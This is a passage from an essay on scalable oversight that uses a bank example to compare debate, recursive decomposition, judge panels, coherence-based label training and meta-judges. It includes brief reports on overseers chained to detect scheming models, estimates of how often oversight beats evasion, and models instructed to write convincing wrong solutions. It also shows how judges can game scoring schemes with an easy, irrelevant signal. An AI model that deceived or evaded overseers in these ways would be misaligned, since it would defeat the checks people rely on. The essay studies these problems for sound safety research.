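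That makes HCH a foundationalist design. Even if every question is new, the reason for trusting the answer is always that this person is good at short tasks, whereas infinitists want a new reason at every step. If she never thinks about leap years, no copy of her will ask what the program does on 29 February. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of a model have none of the politics and conflicting incentives of a human team, but they also have no colleague with a different background who might notice what they all overlook.

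### Knowledge that does not split

The "factored cognition hypothesis," as Harth calls it, is the claim that each question breaks down into easier ones whose answers settle it. There are good reasons to doubt this. A loan officer who has interviewed thousands of applicants may sense that one of them is lying without being able to say what gave him away. A team of novices, each with 15 minutes and one small question about the interview, might never reach the same conclusion.

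Christiano and colleagues reply that a split only has to help a little. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy, the model has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that don't divide into parallel parts. The finished model does not have to follow the tree, so it may learn to consider the problem as a whole. These are good replies to the worry that training would stall, but they do less to justify trust in the result, because an answer can be 10% better than the model's own guess and still be wrong.

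For tasks that do not decompose easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) instead divides the work by the supervisors' expertise and has each expert say which answers are wrong. A heart specialist, for example, might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. This avoids splitting the question, but it requires a list of possible answers for the experts to rule out.

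### Errors that accumulate

Suppose each question splits into three, for four rounds. The tree then has 81 leaf questions and 40 splits, which makes 121 judgements. If each judgement is independently right 99% of the time and the final answer needs all of them, the answer is secure only about 30% of the time. Random errors are enough to make it unreliable, whereas in debate a dishonest agent has to steer the judge to the points she gets wrong.

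Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their puzzles, where accuracy fell a little with each extra level. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They argue that if people could keep the errors within bounds, the case for the whole series of agents would resemble a proof by induction: the first agent is aligned with its user's intentions, and each aligned agent helps to train another. Induction works in mathematics because each step preserves the property perfectly. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is only about 37%.

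One remedy is to detect errors as they happen. In some of Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the splitting rule returns a question mark when the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive, so the system doesn't build on them. Another remedy is redundancy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

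They gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

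When p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake. Without voting, a perfect solution would be practically impossible. Meyerson and colleagues' system made every move correctly. Longer tasks need a larger k, but k grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so this kind of redundancy remains practical.

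But if the model is more often wrong than right about a step, voting makes an error more likely. When p is 0.4, the same rule picks the right answer only 23% of the time. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model was confused.

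The researchers also supplied the strategy, and every move had one right answer. Their result is therefore strong evidence that redundancy can control random errors at the leaves, but it provides little evidence about errors in the splits. They report promising early results from letting models propose and vote on splits for multiplying large numbers, where the final answer is easy to check.

### From the tree to the model

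After training, the developers discard the tree and keep a model that answers directly, so the bank would be using that model even if the tree were perfect. Christiano and colleagues say this model may solve the task in a completely different way from the person who split it up.

Harth notes that HCH could play perfect chess by having its copies examine every possible line of play. No trained model can do this, so a model must sometimes find shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on the training questions may fail on an unusual program. The reviewer's grounds for trust also change, because she could have inspected any step in the tree, but the model gives her only an answer.

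*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a possible safeguard in which the person and several copies of the model inspect the model whenever it changes during training. This team should be more capable than the model it inspects, but a fault in the model could go unnoticed if it also affects the copies' advice. The inspection can still reveal a fault when the copies' answers to small questions contradict the model's answer to the large one.

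The bank could also work through the full tree for a random sample of questions and compare the results with the model's answers. That would measure how often the two differ on ordinary questions but would probably miss a shortcut that fails only in rare cases.

### A weaker system vouching for a stronger one

Some plans for automating safety research use each trusted model to help vet the next. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first become convinced that a model called Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and so on. In Hale's terms, this chain is transmissive, because each agent's evidence counts only if that agent is trustworthy. If people are wrong about Agent 0, their trust in every later agent rests on that mistake.

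Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how reliable such chains might be. They assume that oversight succeeds only if every step does, and that the steps are independent. The chance of overall success is then the product of the chances for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose the bank could get from a model it trusts to a much stronger one in three small steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success. All three would succeed with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is better than a single leap with a 0.6 chance. But if each small step had only a 0.8 chance, the probability would drop to about 0.51, and the leap would be better. Three steps beat this leap only if each has more than about a 0.84 chance of success.

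Whether one leap or several smaller steps works best depends mainly on who would have the advantage if the overseer and the system it oversees had equal general ability. Engels and colleagues measure this with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. Suppose that overseeing and evading oversight both improve point for point with general ability, and that the target system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If neither side would have an advantage at equal ability, one leap succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Shorter steps don't help in this case, because even a tiny step succeeds only about half the time. If the overseer would instead have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one leap succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. With such an advantage, the best number of steps rises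 as the target becomes more capable.

Engels and colleagues estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the general gap is 400 points, even with the best number of steps. That is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In three other settings, where random play almost never wins, the estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%. These figures come from a simple form of debate and from older models that the researchers prompted to play their parts. Real steps may also depend on one another, which could make a chain more or less reliable than the product of its steps' success rates.

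Individual steps might become easier if the weaker system had less to do. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model only has to criticise a stronger model's answers, not solve or judge the whole task. The criticism improved the stronger model's results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. That is encouraging for training, but a chain of trust also needs someone to decide when the stronger model is good enough to become the next overseer.

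### How far decomposition can go

Researchers disagree about whether such schemes could work for arbitrarily powerful models. Critics argue that some problems require a long series of thoughts, each building on the last, which adding more copies cannot speed up much. If the copies work in turn, each can pass on only what fits in its message to the next. Splitting the work into smaller pieces makes each piece easy to check, but safe pieces can combine into something unsafe, as the overlapping transfers did.

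Many supporters accept that the schemes may have a limit. Some think it would be enough to oversee models somewhat more capable than people, which could then help find better methods. Others put more hope in getting a strong model to reveal what it knows, which would not depend on building up from weaker overseers. The first plan is reasonable only if people can tell whether the models' proposals are good, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is unreliable on exactly this sort of question.

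*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or against supervising a model's individual reasoning steps. Results in mathematics favour supervising individual steps when someone can verify each one, but open-ended work often has no steps that anyone can verify.

The bank would especially want to know whether correct functions combine into a correct program. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 300 programs, each with two to five interacting functions. The models had to write specifications, precise statements of what each function requires and guarantees, from which a verifier could prove the program correct. The paper reports that 99% of the results had correct syntax but only 7% passed verification.

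Newer models have done far better on a different set of programs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced specifications and proofs that passed for 98.2% of 110 moderately complex programs. They had up to eight attempts at each and needed two on average. Because the programs differ, we can't tell how much of the improvement is in joining functions together. The two failures were problems whose human-written proofs needed four and ten lemmas, or intermediate results. Tests in the experiment also caught specifications that were too weak, even in cases where the verifier had accepted the code.

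## Mutual support: coherentism, panels of judges and consistency training

Debate and recursive decomposition both end in small verdicts that people accept without further support. Coherentists think it is a mistake to look for such verdicts. They would have the bank ask how well all its beliefs about the program fit together, including the models' reports, the test results, the account balances and what its staff know about how banking software usually fails.

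### Justifying the whole set at once

BonJour set out the best-known modern version of this view in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Like other coherentists, he held that justification depends on how well the whole system coheres, not on supporting A with B, B with C and C with A. On this view, the demand for a first evaluator is a mistake.

Coherence requires more than consistency. BonJour holds that it increases with the number and strength of the inferences connecting the beliefs, and decreases when the system contains facts it cannot explain. A hundred reports that a hundred different functions are correct may be consistent without supporting one another much. Suppose instead that one model's report is that the program rounds interest down, a second model calculates that this would leave a branch's accounts £3 short, and the accounts are in fact £3 short. Each makes the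 other two more believable.

The isolation objection is that coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be highly coherent and have no contact with the world, like a well-plotted novel. A related objection is that incompatible systems can be equally coherent. If three models write detailed reports that support one another and conclude that the program is sound, someone could write three equally detailed and coherent reports concluding that it is faulty.

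BonJour replied that some beliefs occur to us without our inferring or choosing them, as when I look up and believe there is a red book on the desk. He required a coherent system to treat a good range of these "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs as reliable. Some of them would soon contradict an invented system, so a system that stays coherent for a long time while accepting them is probably close to the truth.

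It is hard to say whether this reply keeps the theory coherentist. BonJour insisted that spontaneous beliefs are justified only by the system's other beliefs about when spontaneous beliefs are reliable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories giving such beliefs a special role often count as weak foundationalism, on which coherence strengthens support that some beliefs already have. On either reading, a panel of models at the bank needs a steady supply of results that its members don't control, such as account balances.

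### Three judges who agree

The comparison with agreeing witnesses comes from C. I. Lewis, who explained in 1946 why even unreliable witnesses can be convincing together. If they tell the same story independently, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely".

Suppose the bank thinks its program is as likely to be sound as faulty. Three judges, each right 70% of the time in either case, all call it sound. If they work independently, the chance of this is 0.7³ = 0.343 when the program is sound and 0.3³ = 0.027 when it is faulty. The bank's confidence should therefore be 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93. Other assumptions about the judges give very different results:

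| The three judges | Confidence in their shared verdict |
|---|---|
| Work independently, each right 70% of the time | 0.93 |
| All copy one source that is right 70% of the time | 0.70 |
| Have an even chance of being either of the above | 0.76 |
| Work independently, each right 50% of the time | 0.50 |

The third figure is closer to 0.70 than to 0.93 because agreement is itself evidence of copying. Judges who copy one source always agree, while the independent judges would all agree only 37% of the time. After seeing them agree, the bank should raise its estimate of the probability of copying from 50% to 73%. More judges strengthen this effect. If ten judges agree, the chance that they copied is about 97%, and confidence in their verdict falls to 0.71. Models trained on much the same text could show a similar effect without literally copying.

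Lewis's witnesses also had many possible stories to tell, unlike the bank's judges. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a hypothetical crime with ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of being guilty. Independent witnesses name the culprit only 30% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the chance that he is guilty rises to 30%. If two do, it rises to 62%, and if three do, to 86%. Agreement raises the chance this much because witnesses who are wrong seldom name the same suspect.

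A yes-or-no question loses this advantage because there is only one way to be wrong. Two models that independently pick out the same line among 10,000 therefore give the bank much better evidence than two models that just answer "faulty". A verdict of "sound" doesn't identify a line, so agreement on it can't provide this stronger evidence.

### Amplifying credibility and creating it

Lewis thought that each witness must have some credibility before agreement can help. BonJour used the same example to argue that none is needed as long as the witnesses are independent. Michael Huemer and later Erik Olsson showed that Lewis was right on the standard definition of independence, which requires that once we know whether a claim A is true, one report of it makes another no more or less likely. Call the reports E₁ and E₂. Then

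odds of A after both reports = odds before × P(E₁|A)/P(E₁|not A) × P(E₂|A)/P(E₂|not A).

Agreement among independent judges can increase credibility only if their individual reports already have some. If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged when taken alone, its likelihood ratio is 1, and any number of such reports will leave the odds unchanged. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 7/3, and three such judges who agree multiply the odds by about 12.7.

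This depends on the definition of independence. Lewis used a weaker one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it allows agreement to create credibility. Something like this can happen when witnesses are equally honest but nobody knows how honest they are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two witnesses are both truthful, and otherwise both are liars who each pick a wrong suspect at random. If one witness names Smith, the chance that he is guilty stays at 10%. If both name him, the chance rises to 50%, because two liars would rarely choose the same wrong name. So BonJour was partly right that agreement can show that sources are reliable. But the calculation relies on knowing how liars choose, and that knowledge did not come from the agreement. The effect vanishes with a yes-or-no question, because two liars would always give the same wrong answer.

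A more awkward result for coherentists is that, even when sources are independent and individually credible, no informative measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this, as did Olsson separately.

Suppose a program has ten modules, one of them faulty. Two judges each know the answer with some probability and otherwise guess at random. They might agree on the exact module, or only on a group of three that contains it. Agreement on the exact module is more coherent by a measure Tomoji Shogenji proposed, P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), scoring 10 against 3.3 for the group. If each judge has a 50% chance of knowing the answer, the exact verdict is also more likely to be right, with a probability of 93% against 89% for the group. If each has only a 10% chance, the exact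 verdict is less likely to be right, at 33% against 45%. The bank therefore needs some idea of how good the judges are to tell how far to trust a striking agreement.

Some philosophers reply that these proofs hold the wrong things constant. Computer simulations also suggest that, on most measures, greater coherence usually goes with greater probability. That may be enough for everyday reasoning, but it is less reassuring when somebody has selected or trained the judges.

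### Panels and majority votes

If each model on a panel is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. But a two-to-one verdict is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single model's, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two.

A cheaper version of a panel is to ask one model several times and take the majority answer, but this can't correct a misconception that appears in most of the model's answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each item ten times and trained Llama 3 models on the majority labels. The trained models were 75.1% accurate at recognising correct solutions to school maths problems and 81.9% accurate on common misconceptions. Models trained on the correct labels scored 78.1% and 92.0%.

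Finding out that the judges are better than chance on this kind of work brings in outside information. This usually requires items with known answers, or human verdicts like those behind the panel results in *When AIs Judge AIs*. The panel in the FormalJudge experiment had no such check.

### Rewarding judges for predicting one another

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest judgement when nobody can check the answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for things like product reviews. The organiser scores each reviewer by how well her report predicts another reviewer's. They proved that if the others are honest, she does best by being honest too. The method relies on outside information, because the organiser must already know how different people's opinions tend to be related.

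Later versions estimate that relation from other items. Two judges might gain a point if they agree about the same program and lose one if the first judge's verdict on one program matches the second judge's verdict on a different program. A pair that calls every program sound scores zero, because the gains and losses cancel.

Suppose half the programs are sound and two honest judges are independently right 70% of the time. Their verdicts match 58% of the time on the same program and 50% of the time on different programs, so they score 0.08 points on average. Now suppose both judge only by whether the comments are tidy, and that half the programs have tidy comments. Their verdicts always match on the same program and still match 50% of the time on different programs, so they score 0.50. The scheme rewards any signal the judges share, so they can score higher by using an easy, irrelevant signal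 than by judging honestly.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, tested a related score on groups of about five maths problems on similar topics. GPT-5 wrote either honest solutions or, when instructed to, incorrect but convincing ones. The judge, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. Qiu and colleagues then used a logarithmic version of Shogenji's measure to calculate how much more probable the solutions were together than separately, according to the judge. This score was higher for the honest solutions.

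This result is promising because the judge could hardly have solved the problems itself. It fits Lewis's explanation, since errors invented separately do little to make one another more likely. But a model that made the same conceptual mistake in all five solutions might still score well, and the model that wrote the deceptive solutions had not been trained to beat this score.

### Training on labels that predict one another

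Wen and colleagues took the idea further by having a model produce its own training labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, works like this:

1. The developers collect unlabelled items, such as solutions to maths problems, and give about eight of them random labels of "true" or "false".
2. The algorithm picks an item and finds the label that the model considers most likely, given all the other labels so far.
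3. It repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that both have the label "true".
4. It keeps the new label if the whole set's score goes up. If the score goes down, it may still keep the label, but this becomes less likely as the search continues.
5. The developers train the model on the finished labels.

The score is U = αP − I. To compute P, the algorithm hides each label in turn, takes the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and adds up the results. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the weight of P relative to I. The second term matters because a set in which every label is "true" is very predictable and would score well on P alone. When the task was to compare pairs of chatbot replies, the search almost always gave every example the same label unless the researchers enforced consistency.

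The method scored 77.0% on maths and 90.9% on misconceptions, close to the 78.1% and 92.0% achieved by training on the correct labels. On judging which reply was more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. It also guessed the gender of blog authors correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, now several generations old, with a reward model built this way. On average the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model. When the researchers tested the reward models themselves, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the unsupervised one.

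### Where the outside information enters

The labels can match the truth because the model has already learned from a lot of human writing. Qiu and colleagues describe the supervision as "already embedded in the pretrained prior", the probabilities the model has before this extra training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under that prior. They also prove a worst-case guarantee for methods that combine some known answers with a preference for coherent ones. The guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. If most of what people have written about a topic is wrong, the most coherent answers can still be wrong despite the guarantee.

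Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a task that defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's training connected that preference with good poetry, and the method did no better than guessing. The bank's directors may have wishes that are just as hard to guess from other people's writing.

The pretrained model also helps with the objection from rival systems. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, final accuracy fell only moderately, so the search did not settle on labels that reversed true and false. An older method, contrast-consistent search, has no such protection. It looks in a model's activations for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. Swapping every "true" and "false" leaves the result just as consistent, so researchers score it both ways and report the better figure, which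 requires knowing the right answers.

Coherence also doesn't show when to stop. Qiu and colleagues had a small model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but individual runs peaked at an average of 45.9%, typically around halfway through. Here too, picking the best round requires knowing the right answers. In early trials, the model sometimes settled on answers that were coherent but poor, so the researchers had it draw half its revisions from its original state.

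### Coherence around the wrong feature

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. Correctness may be the most noticeable difference between solutions in a maths benchmark, but something else may be more noticeable in real work.

They tested this by adding to each maths problem a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the grammatical tense, which is presumably less salient to models, lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than two points. When asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. This illustrates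 the isolation objection, because the labels were consistent with one another but tracked the wrong feature.

A second test was to spot malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The bank would face a similar imbalance, since most of its code is presumably fine. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as which of two is larger, scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. So a few outside labels on easy questions can help a lot, but not reliably.

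Canavan and colleagues also pooled up to 256 probes, reversing any that disagreed with the group more often than not. This helped only partly. The rule is risky because it would reverse the verdicts of a probe that was right when the group was wrong.

They tested a method that needs less compute than Wen and colleagues' method and that earlier work had found about as accurate. In it, the model repeatedly relabels items using its previous labels as examples. They did not test Wen and colleagues' method itself or methods that retrain the model. The results are still a serious warning, because the bank would use such methods where it had no answers with which to detect the failure.

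### Fluent explanations of the wrong cause

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents experimental evidence against trusting coherent explanations. In one task, a language model chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, and explained why they should make a program faster. Its choices helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, the model predicted fewer failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory. The program sped up slightly, but the rate of failed look-ups stayed the same.

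In the other task, the model adjusted the training of a neural network and had far more information about what was happening. Its explanations were right 90% of the time and its actions worked 60% of the time. Chacón Sartori concludes that coherentism and foundationalism both fail.

The compiler result shows that a fluent explanation can easily be wrong. It is weaker evidence about coherentism, because Chacón Sartori assumed that every explanation was coherent instead of measuring coherence, so the experiment can't show whether the more coherent explanations were right more often. BonJour would also count the unchanged measurement as part of the system, where it makes the model's explanation less coherent. Foundationalism is a theory of when beliefs are justified, and a correct diagnosis can be well justified even if the treatment fails.

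### Models that vouch for models

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, object to systems in which an AI agent consults an "expert" tool that is really another language model. The software files the expert's opinion alongside database records as an observation, and the agent's claim then looks better supported than it is. Their "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing" makes three assumptions:

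1. The system treats the agent's outputs and the tools' outputs as the same kind of claim.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
3. Claims that models generate can affect how much standing the system gives to other claims.

One model's claim can therefore raise the standing of another's without any new observation. Romanchuk and Bondar call this circular and conclude that using models as judges is "structurally unsound" unless the system keeps opinions and observations apart. They say that better models would not help.

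The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, as Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge, but calling it "circular" is too strong. In a circle, the second model's verdict would depend on the first's, but the theorem requires only that both verdicts be of the same kind. Two human witnesses also give the same kind of evidence, yet their agreement still counts as evidence. If the bank has tested a judge on programs with known faults, its verdict on a new program is evidence, and a more accurate judge gives better evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude such evidence by defining support as observations plus independently validated rules, and by counting a judge's track record as neither.

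Their objection does apply when the second model reads only the first model's report, as in one of their examples, where a "validator" approves an analyst's claim and the system marks it "validated". They propose labelling every tool by whether it observes the world, calculates from observations or generates claims. That would help the bank, but the bank would also need to record what each model had looked at. Three approvals could justify 0.93 confidence if the models read the code independently, but only 0.70 if two of them repeated the first.

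## No last evaluator: infinitism and judges of judges

The bank could also stop looking for a last evaluator and answer every challenge with a further reason, as infinitists such as Peter Klein recommend. Meta-judges, models that evaluate other judges' verdicts, seem to put this into practice.

### No reason is immune to questioning

Klein, in *Infinitism*, challenges anyone who wants the reasons to stop. His argument goes roughly like this:

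1. Someone offers a last reason, E, and says that it needs no further support.
2. We ask what makes E a proper place to stop. If there is no answer, stopping there is arbitrary.
3. Suppose the answer is that E has some property F, such as coming from perception.
4. We ask whether having F makes E more likely to be true.
5. "No" or "I don't know" puts E in doubt.
6. "Yes" supplies a new reason for believing E, so E was not the last reason.

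Klein imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who trusts any belief formed on a Wednesday. Nobody holds this view, because nobody has any reason to think that Wednesday's beliefs are more likely to be true than Friday's. If the bank stops at a human reviewer's verdict, it presumably thinks such verdicts are usually right, which is a further reason that somebody could question. Klein likewise asks coherentists whether belonging to a coherent set makes a belief more likely to be true.

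A modest foundationalist can reply that a verdict may have support before anyone asks these questions. Klein grants that a reliable process gives a belief one kind of warrant, but he thinks having reasons adds a different kind, which the best sort of knowledge requires. For him, a belief becomes better justified as the believer gives more reasons for it, as long as none repeats. This view suits the bank, which has to explain itself to a regulator.

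But it may not favour infinitism in particular. *Infinitism: rival or common ground in answering the epistemic regress?* (2024) argues that foundationalists and coherentists can also accept that people strengthen their justification by answering further questions. The bank could treat a reviewer's verdict as basic and still strengthen its justification by showing how often she has been right.

### Reasons available and reasons given

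An obvious objection to infinitism is that finite minds cannot hold endless reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an endless series may be acceptable for one kind of thing and not for another. Few people mind that there are infinitely many numbers, but an endless series of past events is a problem if time has a beginning and a shortest interval. An endless series of evaluators is a similar problem because each one takes time to run. The series could finish within two hours if the first evaluator took an hour and each later one took half as long as the one before, but no computer can keep halving its running time.

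Klein's answer depends on distinguishing the reasons available to someone from the reasons someone has given. *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism* (Podlaskowski and Smith, 2014) quotes his definitions. A proposition is justified for a person if she has available to her an endless, non-repeating series of reasons for it. Her belief in it is justified once she has traced those reasons far enough for the context. The bank would therefore need to have endless reasons available, but would only have to give a few of them.

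Klein counts a reason as available to a person who is disposed in the right way to cite it. Podlaskowski and Smith doubt that anyone has an endless supply of such reasons, because finite people have no disposition to cite every member of an endless series in the right order. The objection seems even stronger for evaluators. The bank can say what its second model would check, and perhaps its fifth, but it is hard to imagine what would be left for the fiftieth. Being able to add another judge is not a reason for anything until someone can say what that judge would check.

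### Whether an endless chain can produce any justification

Another objection is that a chain in which each member only passes justification along never produces any, just as the endless chain of borrowers never explained where Anne's sugar came from. Klein replies that reasons don't have to pass justification along and that reasoning can create new warrant.

A reviewer of Klein's chapter objected that this creates warrant from nothing if the reason is unreliable and nobody has grounds for it. Klein answered that the warrant comes from the process of finding and citing the reason. This is hard to accept in the bank's case, because a language model can produce fresh reasons for calling the program sound or faulty for as long as anyone keeps asking. Klein does add that a belief resting on an unreliable reason isn't knowledge, so he doesn't think citing reasons is enough.

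Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) give a more precise answer in *Fading Foundations*. In 1929 C. I. Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. He thought that if every claim rested on a reason that was itself only probable, we would have to keep multiplying fractions, and the probability would shrink to zero. Hans Reichenbach objected that Lewis had left out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis did not give in, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a series could settle on anything other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without having answered, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example of a series that settles on a value above zero.

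We can adapt it to the bank. The first judge's verdict is that the program is sound. Each evaluator above it gives the verdict that the one below did its checking properly. Let a be the probability that a verdict is right when the next one up is right, and b the probability that it is right when the next one up is wrong. Since a careless check can still reach the right verdict, b need not be zero. If p₀ is the probability that the first verdict is right, and p₁ is the same for the next one up, then

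p₀ = a·p₁ + b(1 − p₁) = b + (a − b)p₁.

The same equation gives p₁ in terms of p₂, and so on. Substituting n times gives

p₀ = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + b(a − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + (a − b)ⁿpₙ.

As long as a − b is less than 1, the last term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, and the other terms add up to

b / (1 − a + b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. So Lewis was wrong, and a chain with no first member can give a definite, nonzero probability. His multiplication is correct only when b is zero, as in the chains that Engels and colleagues studied, where one failed step makes the whole chain fail.

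The table shows how much the top evaluator matters in finite chains with the same values of a and b.

| Levels between the first verdict and the top | First verdict is right, if the top one is right | First verdict is right, if the top one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| No top | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The influence of distant evaluators fades because a right verdict at one level makes a right verdict at the level below more likely but not certain. Switching a verdict from wrong to right raises the probability that the next one down is right from 0.2 to 0.9, a difference of 0.7. Ten levels down, the effect is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percentage points. Atkinson and Peijnenburg compare this to a bacterium that may have inherited a trait. It matters a good deal whether its mother had the trait, but hardly at all whether an ancestor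 hundreds of generations back did.

This also gives a non-arbitrary reason to stop. Someone who decides in advance how much accuracy she needs can stop when further levels would make too little difference to matter.

A good evaluator's influence also fades with distance, however, just as a bad one's does. If the bank has an auditor who is certain to be right, a verdict one level below hers is right 90% of the time, but a verdict ten levels below is right only 68% of the time. Under this model the bank should put its best evaluator as close to the program as possible, because extra levels in between make the final verdict less reliable.

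The top's influence also fades more slowly when the links are strong. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, a is 0.99 and b is 0.04, so about 60% of that influence would remain after ten levels. If a is 1 and b is 0, nothing fades, and the formula becomes 0/0. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that such a chain is vicious, because it settles nothing without a first member. A chain of evaluators is like this if each one says only "the verdict below me is right". Each verdict is then right exactly when the one below it is, so they are either all right or all wrong, like Priest's row of objects that are all active or all passive. The probabilistic answer therefore works only if the evaluators do something other than endorse one another.

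### Who establishes a and b

In an endless chain of this kind, all the support comes from the numbers a and b. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that such numbers come from observation. For example, a laboratory can count how many bacteria have a trait among those whose mothers had it and among those whose mothers lacked it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg contrast this with a fairy tale in which mothers pass on the power to turn a prince into a frog. The tale could have the same structure, but its numbers would have no evidence outside the story.

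To measure a and b, the bank would need cases where it knows whether the judge was right and whether the evaluator above it was. It could get these from account balances, programs with planted faults or a reviewer it trusts. The question of where to stop then comes up again, about the measurements instead of the top of the chain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg admit that people can question these numbers too, and say that they are arguing against the foundationalist, not the sceptic. A foundationalist might claim that the measurements are new foundations. Atkinson and Peijnenburg decline to argue over the word "foundations", but point out that a and b give only what to expect if something else is the case.

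The measurements would also have to be precise. If the bank knows only that a is between 0.85 and 0.95 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result for an endless chain could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.86.

Even with exact measurements, 0.67 is only the long-run share of right verdicts among evaluators linked in this way. It would be the same for every program the bank submitted, so the bank can't learn anything about this one from it. Podlaskowski and Smith make a related point by imagining Carl, who calculates probabilities brilliantly but can't understand some of the reasons they belong to. Carl could work out the probability of a claim at the bottom of an endless chain, but this wouldn't justify him in believing it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg have shown that an endless chain can be coherent and have a calculable result, but somebody still has to examine the bank's program for the bank to learn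 about it.

### What a meta-judge does

Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, survey the systems that people have actually built. A meta-judge typically receives the original question, the answer, and the judge's verdict on that answer, including any score and explanation. Often it also receives the rubric. It can then do one of several things:

- It can score a single verdict, so that the system discards any verdict below a threshold.
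- It can compare two verdicts on the same answer and choose the better one.
- It can read a whole pool of verdicts and either pick one or write a final verdict of its own.

Some systems use several meta-judges and combine their scores by averaging, voting or discussion. In one by Yuran Li and colleagues, discarding low-scoring verdicts raised precision (the share of remaining verdicts that were right) by over 15% on the JudgeBench benchmark. Calculating that figure required right answers from outside the system.

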